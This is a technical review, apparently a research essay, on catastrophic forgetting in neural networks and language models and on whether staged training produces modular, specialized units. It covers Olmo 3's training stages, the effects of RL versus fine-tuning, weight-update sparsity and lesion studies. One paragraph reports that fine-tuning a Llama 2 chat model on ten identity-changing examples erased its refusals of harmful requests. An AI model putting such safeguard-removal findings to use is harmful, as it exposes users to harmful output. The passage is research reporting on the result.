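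In a second task, networks separated two mixed signals. With the mutual-information penalty, the modularity of the wiring (Q) was 0.088 when large weights were also penalized and 0.013 when they were not, although the activity was about equally modular in both cases. Pressure to separate the activity of units may therefore have little effect on the wiring unless large weights are also penalized.

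The energy argument for separate units doesn't apply to the memory networks, so their mixed units don't contradict Dorrell and colleagues, even though all four combinations of the two bits can occur. The networks used tanh units, which can be negative and so don't need constants to keep them above zero, and the loss had no direct penalty on activity.

### What a test of sequential training has to control

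A comparison of sequential with interleaved training is fair only if both groups of networks receive the same examples, task signals and number of weight updates. Without the interleaved group, a high modularity score could come from the input, the range of the data or operations shared by the tasks.

The networks should also use the same activation function and the same penalties on weights and activity. Sequentially trained softplus networks could have more specialized units than tanh networks trained on interleaved tasks even if the order of training had no effect. Training both types of network on both schedules would show whether the effect of order depends on the activation function.

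Networks also need to be matched for size, since Wu and Gu's experiments suggest that a result at one size may not hold at another. Their initial weights need to be matched too, because these can determine whether a network learns in the rich or lazy regime. In Flesch and colleagues' simplified tree task, rich networks compressed the information that was irrelevant in each context, while lazy ones preserved the full layout of the input.

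Sparsity is harder to control because training may change it. Giving both groups of networks the same number of connections can rule out sparse wiring as the explanation for a higher Q. But sequential training might make networks modular by first making them sparse, as a connection cost may do in evolved networks, and matching sparsity would then hide a real effect. It would be better to report the difference in Q with and without matching. Researchers also need to check the share of units active on a typical example, since a densely wired network can have sparse activity.

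Both groups need the same measure of modularity. *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026) attributes some conflicting findings about neural codes to inconsistent definitions. The measure also has to cover all the relevant variables. Dorrell and colleagues simulated networks that tracked three objects with separate units for each. When they analysed only two of the objects, whose positions were correlated with the third's, the third object's units appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

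Even in a well-matched comparison, a difference in modularity between sequential and interleaved training would not prove that forgetting caused it. Each phase of sequential training may contain only some combinations of the variables, and Dorrell and colleagues' argument implies that this alone could change how units encode them. One test of forgetting's role is to compare a sequence in which the old tasks never return with one in which they return repeatedly, so that forgetting raises the loss. If both sequences increase modularity equally relative to interleaved training, pressure to retain the old tasks is unlikely to be the cause.

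## How much do language models forget from one training stage to the next?

Language models are trained in stages, each on different data, which makes them the most important practical case of sequential training. They are an obvious place to check whether forgetting pushes networks to become modular, but developers work hard to limit forgetting. In the best-documented open model, most test scores rise or hold steady from one stage to the next, and some fall by several points. Some apparent forgetting is also temporary, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

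### The stages of an open model

The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate weights from every stage of Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion or 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages that produce the base model. For the smaller version they are:

| | Pretraining | Midtraining | Long-context extension |
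|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Gradient steps | 1.4 million | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00030 | 0.00021 | 0.00021 |
| Final learning rate | 0.00003 | 0 | 0 |
| Main data | Web pages (76%), academic documents (14%), code (7%) | Web pages and academic documents (32%), code (20%), math (19%), questions and answers (14%), worked reasoning (8%), instructions (6%) | Midtraining data (66%), long academic documents (34%) |
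| Carried over from the stage before | – | About 37% | 66% |

Midtraining continues pretraining on data chosen to improve math, coding and question answering. The third stage extends the length of text the model can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

About 27% of the midtraining data is web pages and academic documents from pretraining, filtered for quality. Ettinger and colleagues kept them so that the data would not shift too abruptly. Another 10% is code from the pretraining collection, half of it rearranged so that the model has to fill in a missing middle section.

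Midtraining is brief, but its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, starts about seven times higher than it was at the end of pretraining. In the 32-billion-weight model, it starts about three times higher.

Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, goes through three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate about 2.3 million example answers. These examples are conversations, instructions and problems, and include no ordinary web pages. In preference tuning, it learns to favor the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. By this point, most of the pretraining data no longer affects the loss.

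Outsiders can't check how much closed frontier models forget, because their developers don't release the weights from each stage. Releasing weights only partly solves the problem. Ettinger and colleagues note that leading open research on reinforcement learning has relied on models whose pretraining and midtraining data are secret.

### What happens to the scores

The next table shows average scores for both sizes of Olmo 3 after each of the first three stages.

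| | Math | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | General question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion: pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| long-context extension | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| 32 billion: pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| midtraining | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
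| long-context extension | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 79.7 |

Midtraining raised every average, but long-context extension lowered the math score by 5.4 points in the smaller model and 8.3 in the larger one, even though two thirds of its data came from the midtraining mix. This stage also changes how the model encodes the position of each token, so overwriting may not explain the whole drop.

The carried-over data, a form of replay on a large scale, seems to have prevented a larger loss. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, Ettinger and colleagues compared two mixtures of long documents and shorter midtraining data. Scores on a set of ordinary tests fell by 2.5 points when a third of the data came from midtraining, and by 0.8 points when two thirds did.

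K2-V2, another open model, lost more. This LLM360 model, which has 70 billion weights, scored 77.1 on general question answering after pretraining and 69.4 after the next stage, while its math score rose from 46.1 to 60.1. Its question-answering score recovered to 75.6 over three further stages.

A one-sided midtraining mix can also hurt performance. When Ettinger and colleagues left out math, code and worked reasoning, the model scored 27.5 on math and 11.9 on code, compared with 57.3 and 31.2 for the final mix. Much of this gap comes from skills the model never learned. But 11.9 is well below the 19.8 that the smaller Olmo 3 scored on code after pretraining, so the model probably forgot some of what it knew. The comparison is inexact because the trial may have started from earlier weights.

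In the later stages, gains in one skill sometimes came with losses in another. These are scores for the 32-billion-weight Think model:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Exact instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
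| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference tuning raised the chat score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning eventually undid the whole gain. Factual recall fell by 6.1 points over the same period. Repeated runs typically vary by about 1.2 points on the chat test and 0.2 points on the recall test, so chance can't explain the drops. However, another language model judges the chat test, so the lower score may reflect a change in style as much as a lost skill.

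Ettinger and colleagues chose their training recipes by testing many skills at once, so their scores probably understate how much a model would forget in an arbitrary sequence of stages.

### Forgetting that hides knowledge

A model's test score can collapse even when the model still has the skill being tested. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues included special markers for conversation turns in the midtraining data, and the score on grade-school math problems fell from 49 to 0. The model had begun to write the markers into its answers, mainly causing the scoring program to fail to read those answers. When the data used the same layout but with ordinary text in place of the special markers, the score was 46.

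*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes an equally abrupt loss in a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The model's score on a test of whether it resisted harmful requests fell from 100% to 0% after ten passes through ten examples that gave it a new identity. To restore the old behavior, the researchers collected ten harmful requests and had the original model write refusals to them.

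Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that retraining on a few old examples like these can reverse such a loss. This resembles the savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg found in their addition network. Palit and colleagues also show that old knowledge can sometimes return without any old examples.

Researchers pretrained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of imaginary people, A and B. For each type of fact, such as hometown, group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly eroded. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups' facts declined slowly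 and steadily.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified network. All questions about hometowns are similar, so a training step on one of them also changes the hidden activity for the others. For an old fact, the activity changes at a rate of about

−α × (average gradient of the loss over the new facts)

where the gradient is with respect to the hidden activity and α measures how much the questions have in common. The new facts initially agree on one thing, that the answer lies in B's half, so they push all the old facts in the same direction. What is specific to a new fact affects its own activity with a weight of only about 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. If α is 0.5 and there are 1,000 new facts, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.001. The common shift therefore comes long before the individual facts.

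For example, suppose the model gives the correct old answer, Boston, a score of 5, another old answer 3 and each new answer 2. If the common shift adds 4 to every new answer's score, the new answers all rise to 6 and outscore Boston. But Boston still outscores the other old answer, and subtracting the shift would make Boston the top answer again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

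The recovery depends on normalization layers, which keep the size of the hidden activity fixed, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has started to learn the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart. Gradient descent therefore reverses it, which also makes the old facts accessible again. But changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

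In OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion weights, old facts came back after training on invented people with random employers and cities, but not after training on real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. Even then, most of the lost facts were still in the weights. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each table of weights restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size did not.

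The study tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways. But it shows that a network can regain old knowledge as a side effect of learning new facts, even when nothing rewards it for doing so, and that this requires no separate modules.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

The training method also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on math, science questions or software tool use. They produced dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning new skills and keeping old ones.

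Six tests measured skills unrelated to the new task, including common sense, coding and following instructions. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on these tests barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. When the new task was math, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with substantial drops.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model's answers from its original ones. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

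KL = the sum, over all possible answers, of new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model is given a picture of an even digit, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. Before training, it answers "4" with probability 0.5, "2" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit with probability 0.4. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own correct answers more likely. If it keeps their proportions, the model ends with probabilities of 5/6 for "4" and 1/6 for "2", and its KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.6) = 0.51. If supervised fine-tuning uses examples whose answer is always "2", the model ends with a probability of 1 for "2", and the divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the fine-tuned one differs much more from the original.

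Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the original model. They also trained a small network to recognize clothes and then trained it on a digit task. The divergence on the digit task explained 93% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. When the old and new probabilities were swapped in the formula, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in this network and 71% in the language models.

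However, reinforcement learning has no special ability to protect old skills. When the researchers gave the small network training labels chosen to minimize the divergence, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Learning from bad answers doesn't explain reinforcement learning's advantage either. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like ordinary reinforcement learning, while one that used both good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

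Changes in the weights were poorer predictors of forgetting. In the small network, they explained 34% to 58% of the variation, even when weighted by Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation. This fits the curvature formula, in which the harm depends on the direction of a change as well as its size.

Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier-scale models, and they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old skills. The losses in Olmo 3 Think also show that a model can forget during long reinforcement learning, at least after other stages of fine-tuning.

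### Long pretraining and gradual transitions

Developers often pretrain models for much longer than makes the most efficient use of computing power, because a small, well-trained model is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the most efficient amount of training data at roughly 20 tokens per weight and recent practice at hundreds to thousands. The two sizes of Olmo 3 were trained on about 850 and 170 tokens per weight.

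This may make later stages more disruptive. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, after extended pretraining, fine-tuning or other changes to the weights did more damage to several models. In the curvature formula, d′Hd would be larger for the same change d. The paper's theory predicts the worst damage when the new task is poorly aligned with pretraining, in which case limiting the changes may not prevent it. The Olmo 3 scores can't test whether longer pretraining has this effect, because they include no otherwise identical model with less pretraining.

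Midtraining can make the transition from pretraining to fine-tuning more gradual. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) tested models that were pretrained on general web text, midtrained on mixtures of that text and specialized data, and then fine-tuned on a target dataset. Midtraining helped more when the mixture's token frequencies were closer to the target dataset's. The correlation between this similarity and the benefit was strongest in small models, reaching 0.87 in those with 70 million weights. Including instruction data in the mixture gave almost no benefit for later fine-tuning on code.

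These gains show that a model learns the target data better, which is evidence of transfer but not of retention. Making the stages more similar doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In Lee and colleagues' student networks, somewhat similar tasks interfered with each other more than very different ones did.

### When documents return in a cycle

Developers rarely repeat the whole sequence of stages, but repetition can change how language models forget. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one document after another in a fixed order, then repeated the cycle. The models forgot each document while they trained on the others, but began to recover it before it came around again. Each input contained only one document, so the models could not have learned the order from documents that appeared together.

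Scale mattered. The recovery emerged as the networks got larger, and it became more robust with more weights.

In the networks of Sandbrink and colleagues, fast gates selected the right weights only after a task returned and caused errors, but in the language models, training on other documents lowered the loss on a document before it returned. By the slope formula, this suggests that the gradients of the other documents were, on balance, aligned with that of the returning document. The recovery therefore looks more like transfer between documents than separation into modules.

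### Do the stages create pressure for modules?

Forgetting can shape a network's structure only if performance on the old task still affects something that training optimizes. Midtraining and long-context extension meet this condition when they include data from the earlier stage. But that data also reduces forgetting and makes the training more like interleaved training, which can produce modules for reasons other than forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, getting worse at predicting ordinary web text doesn't increase the loss unless the fine-tuning examples need the same skills.

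When developers test old skills and change the training recipe in response, they add a second form of selection that can penalize forgetting, like the outer loop in meta-learning. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran more than 80 short trials of math data alone and five rounds of tests on complete midtraining mixes, and tried several learning rates for supervised fine-tuning.

But this selection acts on recipes, and only indirectly on internal structures. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested how recipe selection affects modularity. A recipe might be chosen because it produces useful modules or because it includes more old data, and the test scores would not show which. A new model that starts from random weights also inherits only the recipe, whereas the offspring in evolution experiments inherit the network itself.

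Ordinary staged training also doesn't keep one part of the network fixed while the rest changes, unless developers add something like an adapter. Some of the network's organization may survive anyway. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of two midtraining runs that used the data in different orders, and the result did better at math than either run. Such averaging tends to work only when both networks use their units in compatible ways, so the two runs probably kept much of the organization they inherited from pretraining, though this doesn't show that the organization was modular.

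It is also unclear how much the stages conflict. Models midtrained on mixes with more math and code did worse on general questions, but those mixes also contained less data for such questions. When Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked reasoning to an earlier mix without increasing its size, every average score improved, and the math score rose from 43.1 to 48.7. If gradients from different kinds of data mostly point in similar directions, sharing weights is an advantage.

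Language models can often identify the task from the text, but sequential training may not teach them to use this information, just as Flesch and colleagues' network did not learn to use its task signal. Something similar may have happened when Olmo 3 wrote conversation markers into its answers to math problems.

Separation into modules would also have to work better than the alternatives. Replay and making only small changes to the model's answers already reduce forgetting without modules. Large models also have room to keep tasks in separate directions. The smaller Olmo 3 represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so its tasks could use nearly perpendicular subspaces while sharing every unit.

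Most language models go through each major training stage only once, which leaves little opportunity for modules to form gradually. Sandbrink's networks specialized only after returning to the same tasks several times.

Forgetting between stages is therefore probably a weak pressure toward modularity. Researchers could look for this effect by measuring functional specialization in the weights the Allen Institute released from each stage and comparing it with that of a model trained on the same data in random order.

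## Does fine-tuning put new skills in a separate part of a language model?

A part of a fine-tuned language model is functionally specialized if it serves one skill and no other. Functional specialization is easy to confuse with two other possible findings. Fine-tuning may change only a small share of the weights, and a new skill may depend on only a few of those changes. Neither finding implies that any part of the model serves only the new skill.

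For example, after learning task A, the network with three hidden units could learn task B by changing only its second output weight. Copying the new value into the network trained only on A would transfer the whole skill, but it would also ruin the output for A, which relies on the same weight.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the published weights of ten language models before and after reinforcement learning, which for them includes preference tuning. Across seven training methods, between 4% and 31.5% of the weights changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning, 14% of the weights changed. Supervised fine-tuning typically changed 85% to 94%.

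Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training for two of the models, but froze every weight that had stayed the same in the first run. The new models scored slightly higher than those from the first run and had almost identical weights. So the frozen weights did not have to change for the model to learn the new skill. The skill may still depend on them, because the changed weights work together with all the others.

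The changes were also spread across nearly every table of weights in the two models examined layer by layer. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports instead that both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning concentrate changes in the middle layers. In either case, a small share of changed weights can affect most of the units. For example, if a random 20% of all weights change, a unit with 4,096 incoming weights will have changes in about 820 of them.

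Some of the apparent sparsity comes from how computers store numbers. Language models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that at each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the stored values did not change. A step usually has to exceed about 1/256 of the weight to change the stored value. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical step is about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take around 13 steps in the same direction.

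Training programs usually keep a second, more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in a model with 30 billion weights, a step changed more than 99% of the values in the precise copy, but only about 0.6% of the bfloat16 values and 0.07% of the values in a coarser 8-bit format. The share of weights that change therefore depends heavily on the number format.

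Reinforcement learning changed weights across the experts in Hu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, although it could have changed only a few experts. Over ten consecutive updates, 98% of the experts' weight tables changed every time.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that Mukherjee and colleagues' cut-off for counting a weight as changed was unreliable because it was the same for large and small weights. Using a cut-off that scales with the weight, they found that reinforcement learning changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in a newer set of models. Supervised fine-tuning still changed more, from 81% to over 99%. In one model with 8 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning changed 99.4% of them, and reinforcement learning then changed 30.5%.

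When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the model's weights in a more precise format removes most of the sparsity without improving performance on the task.

Rounding can't fully explain why so few weights change, because small steps in a consistent direction would eventually change the stored value. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers close to those the model already gives. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers changed only about 9% of the weights, while preference tuning on unfamiliar answers changed over 90%.

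Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning takes small steps that avoid the directions in which the pretrained weights are strongest, while supervised fine-tuning changes these directions more. If the directions that reinforcement learning follows are also flat for old tasks, the curvature formula predicts little forgetting even when the new skill isn't stored in a separate part of the model.

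### Do different skills change different weights?

If each new skill went to its own set of weights, two runs on different data should have fewer changed weights in common than two runs on the same data. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs and calculated how many of the weights changed by one run were also changed by the other:

| What differed | Share of run 1's changes also in run 2 | By chance | Share of run 2's changes also in run 1 | By chance |
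|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and method | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

Runs with different seeds overlapped 1.65 times as much as expected by chance, and runs with different data (general preferences and math) overlapped 1.83 times as much. Changing the data therefore did not reduce the overlap relative to chance, which is evidence against a separate set of weights for each skill.

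Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models that started from the same weights and trained on different datasets, including math and code. In one middle layer, of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs, an average of 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed bands along the rows and columns of the weight tables, in roughly the same places in all the runs.

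To test whether the pretrained weights determined where these changes occurred, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the weight matrices without changing the model's answers. The overlap then disappeared, so the location of the changes depends at least partly on the pretrained weights.

Two training runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* compares the weight changes from two reinforcement-learning runs and finds that they are nearly perpendicular in every layer. Random changes to millions of weights would also be nearly perpendicular, so this result does not establish that the two skills use separate directions in the weights they share. The angle between weight changes also does not show whether the skills use separate task subspaces.

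### Tracing a skill to a few weights

Counting changed weights does not reveal which changes matter. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduced a more direct test called grafting. It copies a chosen set of weights from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one and leaves the rest as they were:

grafted weight = m × fine-tuned weight + (1 − m) × pretrained weight

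where m is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the others. A skill is well localized if a very small set of weights gives the grafted model nearly the same performance as the fine-tuned one. The training method looks for a set that satisfies both conditions.

Successful grafting shows that changing a few weights is enough to add the skill to that model. It does not show that the chosen weights do nothing else, or that they would work without the pretrained weights around them. To establish specialization, researchers would also have to switch off the units the new skill uses and test what happens to old skills.

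Some fine-tuning may add no new mechanism. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines how language models track entities, such as which object is in which box in a story. Models fine-tuned on math did this better than the original model but used largely the same circuit, or set of interacting components. That circuit identified the right entity by tracking its position in the text, and the fine-tuned models handled this positional information better. With the fine-tuned weights, the original model's circuit outperformed the whole original model.

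Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, likewise found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. The model usually learned a small transformation on top of those abilities, which the researchers call a "wrapper". An ability that seemed to have disappeared came back within a few gradient steps when the model trained on a task that needed it. This quick recovery resembles the savings in Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network.

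A wrapper changes how the model uses abilities it already has, so even if it involves only a few weights, it is not a module that holds a new skill. Both studies examined specific tasks, so they don't rule out that fine-tuning creates new specialized parts when it teaches the model something it could not do before.

### Where forgetting occurs

The weights that cause forgetting may differ from those that hold the new skill. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) tests this by freezing one group of weights at a time while a language model trains on new text, mainly in Korean. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to it.

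Most of the forgetting came from the output embeddings of tokens that did not occur in the new text. A token's output embedding is a row of weights, and the model computes the token's score as the dot product of that row with the final hidden activity. The standard training loss raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that never occurs in the new text is never the correct answer, so training only lowers its score.

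Freezing these rows reduced forgetting without making the new text harder to learn, but it failed when forgetting was extreme, as in a small model trained at a very high learning rate. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings changed forgetting by less than 2%.

In these models, learning and forgetting therefore occurred largely in different weights. But an output embedding serves every task that uses its token, so these weights don't divide into old skills and new ones. This suggests that engineers could sometimes prevent forgetting by protecting a few shared weights, without building a module for each skill. The result also fits experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues on image classifiers, where forgetting was greatest in the layers nearest the output.

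### Specialized neurons in finished models

Large language models contain neurons (hidden units) that matter much more for some skills than for others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

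Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much a neuron contributed, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. On average, the top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% if the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% if they were in different domains.

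In a lesion test, they gave the top neurons for one task the activity they would have had on the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on other tasks:

| Domain of the affected neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

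This is good evidence of functional specialization, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning produced it. All six models had been instruction-tuned, and Han and colleagues did not compare them with versions from earlier in training. They cite other work in which circuits were largely the same before and after instruction tuning, which would suggest that much of the specialization comes from pretraining.

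Han and colleagues propose that interference causes the specialization. Predicting ordinary text can require several kinds of reasoning at once, and separate neurons would keep each kind from disrupting the others' computations and weight updates. The experiment does not test this explanation. The explanation also concerns skills learned from mixed data, so even if it is right, it does not imply that sequential training makes a model more modular.

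Whether neurons specialize seems to depend on how researchers divide up the skills. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They divided each neuron's average activity in one domain by the sum of its averages in all four, so a neuron with no preference scores 25%. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons scored above 60% when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, but none of the 939,008 neurons did when the domains were four groups of academic subjects.

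Switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for a language or for code greatly increased the loss in that domain and barely affected the other three. For academic subjects, the damage was much less confined to the targeted subject. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time, so the model represents the subjects differently without using separate neurons for each.

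Armstrong and colleagues suggest that neurons specialize when domains use different tokens. If so, Chinese and English text would mostly change different weights, while biology and physics questions in English would change many of the same ones. Neurons would then specialize without any pressure to avoid forgetting. But they inferred this explanation from finished models and did not test it by changing the training data.

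Even the neurons for code contributed to math. Switching them off lowered accuracy on math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that math and code share neurons.

Some overlap between tasks also exists before training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) tracked a model with 410 million weights from the start of training. They compared the most important 1% of its neurons for two grammar tasks, one using regular nouns and the other irregular nouns. With random weights, the two sets shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. After about 80 steps, the overlap had risen to 53–61%, mostly in two sudden jumps.

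The initial overlap may reflect how alike the two tasks are, since similar sentences activate similar neurons even in a random network. The study covers only the start of training, and this result rests on a few closely related grammar tasks. Still, the result shows that researchers who measure overlap in a trained model should compare it with the overlap in the same model before training.

### Staged and mixed training compared

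*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) is the study closest to a direct test. It trained a small mixture-of-experts model on English and German. One version trained only on English for the first half of training, then on a growing share of German. Another trained on a constant mix of 80% English and 20% German. Both had the same number of examples and almost the same overall proportions of the two languages.

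The model had 86 million weights, and four of its eight layers each had eight experts. Gopinath and colleagues tested whether the experts specialized in three categories of words: irregular forms, regular grammatical forms and words that mark sentence structure. They measured the mutual information between expert and category, which is zero if knowing the expert reveals nothing about the category. In the layer with the clearest specialization, the results were:

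| | Staged | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| First random seed | 0.115 | 0.260 |
| Second random seed | 0.089 | 0.113 |

Mixed training therefore produced more specialization than staged training in both runs and in every layer with experts. The two versions performed about equally well, so the difference is unlikely to come from one being much better trained. An untrained router scored 0.027, about a quarter of the score for staged training with the first seed.

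The higher scores for mixed training came mostly from one language, English with the first seed and German with the second. Staged training gave more similar scores for the two languages. Changing the seed also more than halved the mixed model's score.

These results go against the idea that learning in stages makes a model more modular, but they are weak evidence about forgetting. English never fell below half of the data, so the model had little opportunity to forget it. The measure also concerns word categories, not the two languages. Gopinath and colleagues did not switch off experts to see which abilities depended on them.

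A brief search found no study that compares strictly staged training of a language model with interleaved training and uses lesions to measure specialization.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would train identical models from random weights on the same text in three different orders. The staged order presents all the text from one domain before moving on to the next. The interleaved order alternates randomly among the domains. The cyclic order presents a block from each domain in turn, then repeats the cycle with new text. Each model trains on every token once, so all three use the same amount of computation.

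*When Context Sticks* (2026) makes a similar comparison using models that work out mathematical functions from examples in their input. It trains them on two classes of functions one after the other, in random alternation, or first one alone and then both together. A language-model experiment could also include the last schedule, because it resembles midtraining that keeps some of the old data.

If Armstrong and colleagues are right, English and Chinese would use separate neurons whichever the model was trained on first. The experiment should therefore also include domains with similar vocabulary, such as biology and medicine, and tasks that require different answers to similar questions. Different runs should start with different domains, so that the same domain does not always have the advantage of being the most recent.

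The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up. If it fell during training, as it usually does, the staged model would learn its last domain in much smaller steps than its first. The other conditions should also match, including the activation function and weight penalties. Gopinath and colleagues' results show that two seeds are too few, so each order would need perhaps five or more.

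One outcome would be lesion selectivity. Researchers would find the most important neurons for each domain using one set of examples, switch them off, and measure the damage on other examples. A simple index is

selectivity = (damage to own domain − damage to other domains) / (sum of the two)

Han and colleagues found average losses of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The difference between these losses divided by their sum is 23.4/28.4 = 0.82. Random groups of the same size would provide a baseline.

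This test has a problem if the staged model has forgotten its first domain, because a lesion can't damage a skill that is already gone. The same problem arose with Velez and Clune's evolved networks. Researchers should therefore test the models at the end of every block and again after a short period of identical mixed training. They should report both results because the mixed training could change how specialized the neurons are.

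The other outcome measure would be subspace overlap, calculated as in Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments. With 50 directions per domain in a space of 1,000 dimensions, random subspaces have an average overlap of 0.05, so chance alone would produce almost perfect separation. Measuring the overlap in an untrained model would show how much comes from the text and the architecture alone.

Different explanations of modularity predict different results. The table shows how separate the domains should be after staged and cyclic training, compared with interleaved training:

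| What produces the separation | Staged | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| New domains use idle neurons | More separate | More separate |
| Training favours keeping skills that will be needed again | No more separate | More separate, increasingly with each cycle |
| Domains interfere when the model learns them together | Less separate | Less separate, especially with long blocks |
| Domains use different tokens | About the same | About the same |
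| The separation exists before training | About the same, and close to the untrained model | About the same, and close to the untrained model |

If pressure to retain old skills causes the domains to separate, forgetting should also shrink from one cycle to the next. The effect might appear only in the subspaces, with low overlap between domains but no increase in lesion selectivity. That would mean the model separates the domains without using different neurons for them.

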